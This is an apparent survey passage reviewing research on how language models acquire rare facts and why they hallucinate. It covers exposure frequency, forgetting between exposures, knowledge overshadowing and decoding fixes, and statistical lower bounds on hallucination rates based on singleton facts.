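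In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to web text at different rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also rose gradually, roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, an exposure in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question. With 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9% as much. A fact that is common in Arabic text but rare in English text may therefore behave like a tail fact when someone asks about it in English.

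Developers usually judge a training run by its average loss, so they can easily miss that a model has learned rare facts poorly. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary 16-bit arithmetic with NVFP4, a 4-bit format that makes training cheaper. In web text, the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall as the 16-bit model, but its loss was only about 2% higher. When trained on biographies alone, it needed 1.32 times as many exposures, and its loss was 0.5% higher.

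The group sizes explain part of this. In the biography-only runs, the people who appeared 256 times accounted for half of the biographies. The four rarest groups contained 44% of the people but only 3% of the biographies, so even a large change in how well the model learned them would barely affect the average.

### Forgetting between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked facts from one exposure to the next in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on the models' usual data plus 120 invented passages. GPT-4 wrote the passages, one of which describes the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared once, another 40 appeared ten times in the same words, and the remaining 40 appeared ten times in different words. Repeats were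 100 training steps apart. Each step updates the parameters once, using about 4 million tokens.

Chang and colleagues measured, at every step, the model's log probability for the final words of test sentences about the passages. It rose quickly after each exposure and then began to fall. Ten exposures produced a larger gain than one because each came before the previous gain had worn off. Passages repeated word for word produced larger gains than reworded ones but were forgotten faster, and both ended at about the same level.

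The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion, so longer pretraining seems to help mainly by providing more exposures.

The share of the gain that remained, R, fell by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of steps t since its peak:

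$$R(t) \approx 1 - a \log_{10} t$$

When the 7-billion-parameter model was given reworded passages midway through its training, a was 0.21 on sentences taken directly from the original passages, meaning that about 21 percentage points of the gain were lost with each tenfold increase in steps. About 79% of the gain was left after 10 steps, 58% after 100 and 37% after 1,000. At this rate, nothing would be left after about 56,000 steps, or 230 billion tokens.

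Chang and colleagues conclude that there is a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between exposures to a fact. If the exposures are further apart, each gain in the probability of the right answer disappears before the next exposure, so the probability never builds up, however long training lasts.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. It assumes that each exposure multiplies the probability of the right answer by 1.5, and that what remains of earlier gains in log probability adds up. The table gives the formula's predictions for three facts in a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens.

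| Steps between exposures | Total exposures | Probability just after a late exposure, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | about 640 | 54 times as high |
| 5,600 | about 64 | 2 times as high |
| 56,000 | about 6 | 1.5 times as high |

If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, it reaches 5.4% for the first fact and only 0.2% for the second. The second fact has 64 exposures, but only about a fifth of each gain remains by the next exposure. In this calculation, training for longer at the same spacing would not raise the probability for either fact, because old gains would disappear as fast as new ones arrived.

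These experiments did not test the threshold itself. Chang and colleagues followed forgetting for about 1,500 steps, so the figure of 56,000 extrapolates the trend to almost forty times that length. If forgetting later slows or stops, widely spaced exposures could still add up. Their estimates for the larger model ranged from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the test, the wording and the stage of training. They also measured only probabilities and did not check when the model would begin to answer correctly.

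The threshold also depends on training settings such as batch size. When Chang and colleagues made the batches 16 times smaller, their estimate fell from 230 billion tokens to less than 3 billion. A fact that appears often enough for a model to learn it with large batches could be too rare with small ones.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports similar forgetting when models were trained further on real text containing updated facts. Recall of facts about frequent entities improved briefly and then declined, while recall of facts about rare entities improved little. Earlier mentions of an entity may therefore make new facts about it easier to learn, and counting only exposures to the fact itself leaves those mentions out.

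### Three phases of learning

Zucchet and colleagues studied how recall develops from the start of training. They trained a small model, with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, only on biographies. The standard run covered 64,000 people and showed the model 128 biographies at each of 16,000 steps, so each person appeared about 32 times. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers held back five of these for testing, so the model could not succeed by reciting sentences it had seen.

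They compared the model's loss with the lowest loss possible using only how common each attribute value is, with no information about any particular person. For 100 equally common majors, that loss is about 4.6. If the model's loss on majors is lower, it has learned something about individuals.

Learning went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learned which values were possible and how common they were. In the second, its loss plateaued at the best level possible for a model that knows nothing about individual people. It began to learn which values belonged to which person only in the third. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes the same order in another artificial task, where a model first narrowed its predictions to the possible answers and only later matched them to the right subjects.

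The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so the model needed roughly the same number of exposures per person before the plateau ended. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the person's attributes stay the same.

During the plateau, the model's loss hardly changed, but the model increasingly attended to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. To test whether this change mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but gave it the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau, which suggests that the plateau occurs because the model takes time to learn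 to attend to the name.

The three phases also appeared with other batch sizes and learning rates, and with models of up to 400 million parameters.

### How uneven frequencies help and hurt

In the standard run, every person was equally common. Zucchet and colleagues then made some people more common than others, with the i-th person appearing at a rate proportional to

$$i^{-\alpha}$$

An exponent α of 0 makes everyone equally common, and an exponent of 1 gives Zipf's law. Uneven frequencies shortened the plateau because the most common people appeared often enough for the model to learn how to use a name, and it could then apply the same mechanism to everyone else. The plateau was shortest with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. At higher exponents the plateau grew longer again, probably because the model began to memorise a few very common people instead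 of learning a general mechanism.

A higher exponent leaves the rarest people with fewer exposures. With 64,000 people and the standard length of training, the least common person would appear about 32 times at an exponent of 0, 13 times at 0.6, 7 times at 0.8 and fewer than 3 times at 1. After the plateau, the model therefore learns fastest about the population as a whole when everyone is equally common.

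The best compromise depends on how much of training the plateau takes up. With more people or fewer training steps, a more uneven distribution gave the lowest final loss. Names in real text roughly follow Zipf's law, which is more uneven than the best setting for shortening the plateau in this task. But models also learn many other things from web text, so this does not show that a flatter distribution would be better for pretraining.

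The same trade-off may explain part of the celebrity effect. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar benefit from including people who appear often in the training data. They suspect that the effect was stronger in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments because the non-celebrities there had only one biography each.

A developer can avoid some of the trade-off by changing the frequencies during training. Zucchet and colleagues did this with a warm-up schedule, which trains the model on a small group of people first and then on everyone equally. For example, if the first 1,500 of 8,000 steps cover only 8,000 people, each of them appears about 24 times. All 64,000 people can then appear about 13 times each in the remaining steps, when the model already has the mechanism for recalling facts.

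When there were many people to learn, warm-up worked better than any fixed distribution Zucchet and colleagues tried. With warm-up, a model trained on 128,000 people for 16,000 steps learned 94.9% of their attributes. The researchers also checked whether training on fewer people throughout would work as well. A model trained on 83,000 people learned 97.7% of their attributes, which is only 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000.

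### Confident errors about people the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training text. The model had no information about their attributes, so its best possible prediction was to give each value its usual probability. It did roughly this during the plateau. Shortly afterwards, as it began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it began to make confident false predictions about the others.

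This overconfidence is visible in the loss. If there are 100 possible majors, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 4.6. If it gives 90% to one major, chosen without any knowledge of the person, and divides the rest evenly, its average loss is about 6.8. The trained model's loss on unseen people similarly rose above the level expected with no knowledge.

One explanation is that the model learns a general procedure for turning names into attributes. This procedure would let it recall facts after a few exposures, but would also lead it to make up facts about people whose names it has never seen. These false predictions also made it harder to teach the model about new people by fine-tuning.

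The model still made false predictions about unseen people, but with less confidence than for people it had trained on. Its confidence therefore gave some indication of whether a person was in the training data. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary, and they did not test how the confidence gap changes as the number of people grows.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

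These experiments don't give a single number of exposures that every fact needs. In Zucchet and colleagues' test with biographies of 83,000 people, about 25 exposures per person were enough for nearly perfect recall, but the model was trained on nothing else. Many facts in Lu and Zhang's web text needed more. Allen-Zhu and Li's figures of 100 and 1,000 exposures relate to how much knowledge a model can store in total, so neither is a minimum for learning a single fact.

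The spacing of exposures makes it especially hard to apply these numbers to frontier models. A fact that appears 100 times comes up every 10 million tokens on average in a training run of a billion tokens, but only every 100 billion in a run of 10 trillion. If Chang and colleagues are right about forgetting, the fact is much harder to learn in the longer run. But larger models gain more from each exposure, which makes facts easier to learn. Chang and colleagues and Gaber and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the biography experiments used models less than a tenth that size, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger in a model with a trillion parameters.

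Biographies built from templates also differ from real writing. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created more realistic material for *FictionalQA*, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events. They mixed these into web text and trained existing Llama and Gemma models further on the result. Plain lists of the facts improved the models' answers least, even though the models made more passes through the lists than the documents. Results from template sentences that each state one fact clearly may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model learns from one mention in an article. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also warn that the models may have improved partly by learning what the invented events are generally like, rather than the particular facts.

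Real facts also tend to be connected. For example, a person's birthplace makes some universities more likely than others. Randomly assigned attributes provide no such clues, so a model may need fewer exposures to answer some real questions than to learn an invented fact. These clues can also lead to wrong answers when a person does not fit the usual pattern.

Finally, every sentence in the biographies gives an attribute, so the models had no examples of abstention to learn from. They also had not gone through post-training. Their confident errors show what a base model does with an unfamiliar name, but a frontier assistant that has learned to abstain may respond differently.

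## Training experiments on common facts displacing rare ones

In the experiments with invented biographies, people who appeared often in the training data helped a model learn about those who appeared less often. Common facts can also displace similar rare ones. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named this effect overshadowing. When the researchers asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

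Overshadowing can produce false statements even when all the training text is true. The model combines parts of two true statements into a false one, so it can generate the claim that Brand B's shoes are red even if every sentence about Brand B in its training text describes them as blue.

### What it costs to ignore a detail

In the example of the red and blue shoes, ignoring the brand raises a model's loss by about 0.69 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) per statement when the two colours are equally common, but by only about 0.008 nats when red is 1,000 times as common as blue. Liu and colleagues, who use the example to motivate their PretrainRL training method, say the model then learns how common each colour is overall instead of which colour goes with which brand.

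This comparison changes the number of exposures for both brands. With about 1,000 statements in total, Brand B has 500 in the balanced corpus and one in the lopsided corpus. If Brand B instead keeps one statement while Brand A goes from one to 1,000, the total loss from ignoring the brand rises from 1.4 to 7.9 nats, while the average loss per statement falls. Learning the exception would still reduce the loss, but many more updates now push the model towards red. The calculation alone can't show whether a common competitor makes a rare fact harder to learn when the rare fact's own number of exposures stays the same.

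### Fine-tuning at controlled ratios

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on artificial questions and answers in which one answer was 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as common as another. Two of their four tasks asked when or where an event happened. The third asked about a person's gender, and the fourth contrasted questions such as "who is a renowned physicist?" with versions containing "not". They used random future dates so that the models could not have learned them in pretraining.

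They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was correct:

$$\text{relative hallucination rate}=\frac{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{rare question})}{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{common question})}$$

The rate is the share of rare questions to which a model gives the common answer, divided by the share of common questions to which it gives that answer. A model that gives the common answer to 45% of rare questions and 90% of common ones has a rate of 50%. Other wrong answers to rare questions do not count. The division corrects for common answers that the model failed to learn, but it can also make a weak effect look strong. For example, a model that gives the common answer to 20% of both kinds of question has a rate of 100%.

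The rates for Llama 2 7B rose with the ratio on every task:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Place of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The other models followed the same pattern. Negation produced high rates even at 10:1, probably because language models often respond as if the word "not" were absent, regardless of the frequencies. In a further test with random tokens in place of words, Llama 2's rate rose from 78.5% at 10:1 to 100% at 100:1.

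The training examples differ from the shoes in an important way, because they repeat the same answer for different facts rather than repeating one fact. In a sample from a later version of the place task, five different events have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul", so the model learns something like a rule with an exception. The answers also have nothing to do with the events. The event with the answer "Istanbul" is a company's decision to move its headquarters from Paris to London, so the model can only get it right by memorising it.

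### A law for predicting the errors

The same group looked for a formula that would predict these errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens and varied one factor at a time. They found that the relative hallucination rate R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

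P is the relative popularity, the number of common statements for each rare one. S is the number of parameters in the model. L is the relative length, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare question. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" out of the seven words is distinguishing, so L is 7. The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. If increasing P from 5 to 10 adds eight percentage points to the rate, increasing it from 50 to 100 also adds eight.

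The effect of length is the easiest to observe in a finished model, because a user can change the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, still starting with a dead cat, it gave 50%, which is the answer to the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

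To test the law, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the models trained on random tokens and used it to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, or about four percentage points for a true rate of 50%. The law predicted well across two very different kinds of text, though both had the same artificial structure of common and rare pairs.

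These experiments also help separate the effect of the ratio of common to rare statements from that of the number of exposures. Each group of fine-tuning statements contained one rare statement and between two and 100 common ones. The models made 40 passes through the data, so they processed each rare statement 40 times whatever the ratio. The rise in errors therefore can't come from fewer exposures to the rare fact. It may come partly from longer gaps between exposures, since more common statements mean more training steps per pass, during which the model can forget the rare fact.

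The law can hold only over a limited range, because a straight line would eventually pass 100%. The group tested ratios up to 100:1, whereas the most and least common entities in a real corpus can differ by a factor of a million. The 2024 results for Llama 2 also fit a straight line only roughly. On questions about time, raising the ratio from 25 to 50 added 8.4 points, and raising it from 50 to 100 added 11.7.

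### Do larger models overshadow more?

The most surprising part of the law is the third equation, which predicts that larger models hallucinate more, because larger models usually recall facts better. The 2024 fine-tuning results appear to support it. At a 10:1 ratio of common to rare facts, the hallucination rate on questions about time was 16.5% for Pythia with 410 million parameters and 45.7% for Llama 2 with 7 billion.

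But these models also differed in their training. At a fixed learning rate, the three largest models processed one example per update, and the smaller ones processed 16. All the models made the same number of passes over the data, so the largest were updated about 16 times as often. The models also came from different families, with different pretraining data.

The Pythia models provide a fairer comparison, since they share a design and a batch size. Their average rates on the random-token sentences were:

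| Pythia model | Average rate over the four ratios |
|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 82.1% |

Model size has little, if any, effect on these errors within this family. The largest model is more than 17 times the size of the smallest, but its error rate is less than five points higher, and at 100:1 it made slightly fewer of these errors.

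Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models overshadow more because they are better at finding general patterns, and so extend the common pattern to cases where it does not apply. A 2024 result fits this explanation, since stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that often helps models generalise, also increased the hallucination rate. Both papers add a mathematical bound on a model's error, which shrinks as the number of common statements grows. Because the bound applies only to the common facts, it implies that a model should learn them better, but not that it must get the rare ones wrong.

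### Correcting the answer during generation

The 2025 paper also proposes a remedy called CoDA, which needs no further training. It removes one token at a time from the prompt and checks how much the model's predictions change. If removing the word "African" from a question about famous African researchers in machine learning hardly changes the prediction, the model was probably ignoring that word. CoDA then scores each plausible next token y by how much more probable it is with the full prompt X than with the shortened prompt X′:

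$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

Suppose a model completing "Brand B's shoes are" gives red a probability of 0.90 and blue 0.08. Without the brand, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02. Red scores log(0.90/0.95), or about −0.05, and blue scores log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. CoDA therefore selects blue, even though the model gives red 11 times the probability. This works only if the model has learned some connection between Brand B and blue, so that mentioning the brand raises the probability of blue.

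The researchers compared CoDA with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, greedy | Llama 2 7B, CoDA | Mistral 7B, greedy | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-token facts | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Invented event times | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
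| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Passages that contradict a known fact | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores on the invented event times, by one point for Llama 2 and 2.5 for Mistral. CoDA's gains are large, but more than half of the answers about random-token facts were still wrong. The last two tests measure whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with something familiar. None of the four tests uses closed-book questions about rare real facts, so CoDA's benefit for those is unknown. CoDA also has to run the model again for each token it removes.

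### When the model has the facts but picks the wrong person

A model can give the common answer to a question even when it can state the relevant facts separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. They also asked the models about each fact separately. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, and many errors occurred even when the model had answered the separate questions correctly.

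*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about musicians. The researchers asked the model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the one who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton had been associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Both men recorded for Warner Bros., and the researchers suggest that the model links the label more strongly to Clapton.

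In their account, phrases in a question activate "keys", which are learned associations that lead to particular answers. If k_r leads to the right answer y_r and k_w to the wrong answer y_w, the odds for a question x are

$$\frac{P(y_r\mid x)}{P(y_w\mid x)}\propto\frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{pre}}(x\mid k_r)}{P_{\text{pre}}(x\mid k_w)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common the two keys were in pretraining, and the second compares how strongly the question was associated with each key. If the wrong key was five times as common and the question was twice as strongly associated with it, the odds are ten to one in favour of the wrong answer, all else equal.

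The formula depends on strong assumptions. Hu and colleagues' version assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, so their pretraining frequencies determine which one the model favors. A model that uses the deciding fact in the prompt would violate this assumption. The theory therefore describes what happens when a model does not use that fact, but does not explain why.

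Tong and colleagues tested the account by blanking out phrases in the question, and found that individual phrases affected the answer. They used 91 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly despite having the relevant facts, and in which different phrases strongly favoured different answers. With the question intact, the model gave the right name in 37.9% of repeated attempts. Blanking out the phrase that most favoured the wrong person raised this to 52.4%, while blanking out an unrelated phrase of the same length left it almost unchanged at 38.0%. Blanking out the phrase that favoured the right person lowered it to 15.4%.

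These errors may not all be overshadowing. On the full set of 1,084 questions for which Llama had the facts, it chose wrongly 461 times, or 43%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two names. The model may often have failed to combine the facts and then picked a name almost arbitrarily. Misleading associations were also about as strong in the questions it got right as in those it got wrong. The clearest difference was that phrases pulled in opposite directions in 19.3% of pairs when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right.

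To test the role of frequency directly, the researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on sentences about 100 invented people. Each person had 40 sentences. In the most uneven condition, 28 of these linked the person to one institution and two linked the person to another. The models then had to choose between two people whose supplied biographies both mentioned the same institution, so the institution did not indicate the answer. All three models still shifted toward the person they had seen with that institution more often, and the shift grew with the imbalance.

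The shift varied greatly between models. Switching from one institution to the other changed the relative probability of the two names, averaged per token, by about 76% in Ministral 3 but about 7% in Llama 3.2. These figures measure preference between the names, not how often the models answered wrongly. The researchers also caution that they continued training finished models rather than reconstructing pretraining.

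Errors of this kind may be a minority in ordinary trivia. Tong and colleagues sorted models' errors by apparent cause. They classified 57% of errors on scientist questions with known facts as distraction by the wording of the question, compared with 11% on TriviaQA, where missing or wrong knowledge accounted for 85%. Unlike most trivia questions, the scientist questions were designed to be distracting.

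### Co-occurrence errors after ordinary pretraining

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for displaced answers in models that had gone through ordinary pretraining. They tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J models on facts in 41 relations and counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same document of the Pile. In each of these errors by GPT-J, the wrong answer shares more documents with the subject than the right one does:

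| Statement to complete | Right answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

The third example shows that a fact can be displaced even when it is not rare. Nokia and Bell Labs appear together in far more documents than most pairs of names, but Google and Bell Labs appear together in even more.

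Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 38% were words that co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share was zero when the right answer was the word that co-occurred most often with the subject, and 95% when it was among those that did so least often. This trend is partly built into the measure, because no word can be more frequent than the most frequent one, and almost any wrong word is more frequent than one at the bottom of the ranking. The overall figure is more informative, and it means that 62% of the wrong answers did not co-occur with the subject more often than the right answer did.

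Co-occurrence can also produce right answers. A program that always chose the candidate sharing the most documents with the subject was right about 60% of the time when the candidates were limited to answers used for that relation. GPT-J did no better under the same restriction. A model that relies on such counts can therefore look knowledgeable but give wrong answers when the correct candidate is not the one that co-occurs most with the subject.

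Kang and Choi tried to keep common facts from displacing rare ones by fine-tuning models on facts whose subjects and answers rarely appear together. The models learned the rare facts in the fine-tuning set but did not get better at recalling other rare facts.

### Do artificial imbalances show what happens in pretraining?

The controlled experiments show that a common answer can displace a rare one even when the number of exposures to the rare one stays the same, but they are weaker evidence about how often this happens in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to pretrain a large model for their 2024 paper. The group later trained models from scratch on at most about 20 million random tokens, whereas real pretraining uses trillions of tokens of connected text. Unlike random tokens, real text includes other facts about a subject that could help a model distinguish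 it from competing subjects.

Fine-tuning may also exaggerate the effect. Zhang, Li and Wu found in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models fine-tuned on a few texts tend to learn which words appear together instead of the facts that connect them. A short fine-tuning run on a few thousand similar sentences may therefore encourage the shortcut that these experiments measure.

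Ordinary pretraining teaches models which words occur together. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the preferences of OLMo 2 1B with word counts from its corpus at different points in training. The correlation between them rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. But the preferences concerned social stereotypes, which have no correct answer, so the result doesn't show common associations displacing correct ones.

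Evidence from finished models does not support the claim that overshadowing increases with model size. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) asked models for the identifiers of concepts in scientific databases. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they tended to give identifiers that are common on the web. This tendency was slight in GPT-3.5 and absent in GPT-4. Larger models are also better at recalling scholarly references. These models differ in much more than size, but if overshadowing does grow with size, other improvements seem to outweigh it.

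The experiments also seem to conflict with the celebrity effect, in which training on frequently mentioned people helped models learn about rarely mentioned ones. The two results may both hold because the common answers were more varied in the celebrity data. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each celebrity randomly chosen attributes, so a model that ignored the name could not predict them well. With 100 equally common majors, ignoring the name adds about 4.6 nats of loss per major, compared with 0.008 nats for ignoring the brand of the shoes. In the overshadowing experiments, almost all the common examples had the same answer, so ignoring the distinguishing detail added little loss.

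If this is right, overshadowing depends more on how often similar questions have the same answer than on how famous some subjects are. It should be worst for relations with one dominant answer and for questions that share a distinctive phrase with a much more common question. Researchers could test this by adding invented rare facts to a large pretraining corpus, repeating each one the same number of times, and varying only how many similar facts share a different answer.

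## The statistical theory of facts seen once

Every training corpus leaves out many facts, and a base model produces statements about those too. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a well-calibrated base model must hallucinate at or above a minimum rate, even if it remembers everything in its training text. This minimum depends on singletons, facts that appear exactly once in that text.

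### Estimating how much is missing

Suppose a corpus mentions Ada's birthday five times, Ben's three times, and Cleo's and Dan's once each. Two of these ten mentions state a fact that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. The denominator is the number of mentions, not the number of distinct facts, which is four.

Removing one of the ten mentions at random shows why mentions are the right thing to count. The other nine still contain the fact if the removed mention was about Ada or Ben, but not if it was about Cleo or Dan. The removed mention is therefore new to the rest of the corpus with probability 2/10, and an eleventh mention from the same source should be new about as often. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next mention states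 a fact not yet seen.

The same argument works in symbols. If fact i has probability p_i of being the subject of any one mention, the averages over many samples of N independent mentions are

$$\text{singleton rate}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1},\qquad \text{missing mass}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

In a sample of N mentions, the average singleton rate and the average missing mass differ by at most 1/N. Individual samples can stray from the average, and an estimate from ten mentions is very unreliable. With a million mentions, the singleton rate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass in at least 99% of samples, according to a guarantee cited by Kalai and colleagues in their 2025 paper. With a billion, the margin is about 0.02 points.

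Kalai and Vempala point out that in data with a long tail, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. That fraction counts distinct entities rather than mentions, so it overstates the singleton rate. In NewsQA, for example, the singleton rate is lower than the share of names that occur once, because common names such as CNN account for many of the mentions.

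### From missing facts to false statements

The theory covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give sentences like this a reasonable probability, because people write them. But if the model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false.

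Suppose that 20% of the lunches people write about are missing from the training text. A calibrated model gives unseen lunches about 20% of its probability in total, because that is how often they come up. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. For n training documents, the simplest version of the bound holds with probability of at least 99%:

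$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

The last two terms are usually tiny. If there are a million plausible false statements for every true one, the fraction is 0.03 percentage points. With a billion documents, the last term is about 0.02 percentage points.

Calibration here applies to whole facts rather than tokens. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with a certain probability, those statements have on average the same probability in real text. Token-level calibration would not be enough for the argument. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were calibrated at the token level but mostly produced gibberish.

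The bound differs between kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the posts it writes about lunch. Authors, universities and indexes all list published articles, so few of these should be singletons, and there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models do invent them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references suggests that too few exposures could be another.

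### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem describes a model that writes freely, without a question to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover questions and abstentions. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes gives "I don't know", but it is never wrong. For any learning method and N training examples, they prove that with probability of at least 99%

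$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

On the left, err is the share of the model's responses that are false when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N.

The term 2/min|E| accounts for lucky guesses. E is the set of wrong answers to a question, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. A birthday has 364 wrong answers (ignoring leap years), so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The numerator is 2 because each question has two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know". A question asking only for the month has 11 wrong answers, so the term is 18 points. A true-or-false question has only one, so the term is 200 points and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues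 prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

The term with N allows for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative, and δ measures miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the lower bound is nearly as high as possible. A simple, perfectly calibrated method (δ = 0) has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, with probability at least 99%. The table gives both bounds for birthdays at a singleton rate of 20%.

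| Mentions (N) | Sampling term | Every model's error rate is at least | The simple method's error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | no limit | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% minus δ | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% minus δ | 20.0% |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 points | 19.4% minus δ | 19.9% |

With a billion mentions in the training data, a well-calibrated base model must therefore get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong. The bound is weak for small samples because its constants are loose. This does not imply that models trained on less text make fewer errors.

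The simple method memorises every answer in the training text, including those that appear only once, and guesses at random about the rest. All of its errors therefore concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. The theorem uses the number of singletons to estimate how many such people there are. Real models also forget or never learn many facts that appear once in their training data, as in Lu and Zhang's experiment, and the resulting errors add to the minimum.

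The 2025 paper's introduction states the result more loosely, saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model hallucinates on at least 20% of birthday facts. That wording could suggest a share of people, but the theorem uses the share of mentions. For Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, counting people would give 50%.

### Turning a writer into a judge

The proof of the 2025 theorem compares writing true statements with recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, as common as they are in the source text, and the other half are false statements picked at random from the set E. They use the language model as a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it. Leaving out questions for simplicity, and writing V for the set of true statements, they show that

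$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge an item. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test.

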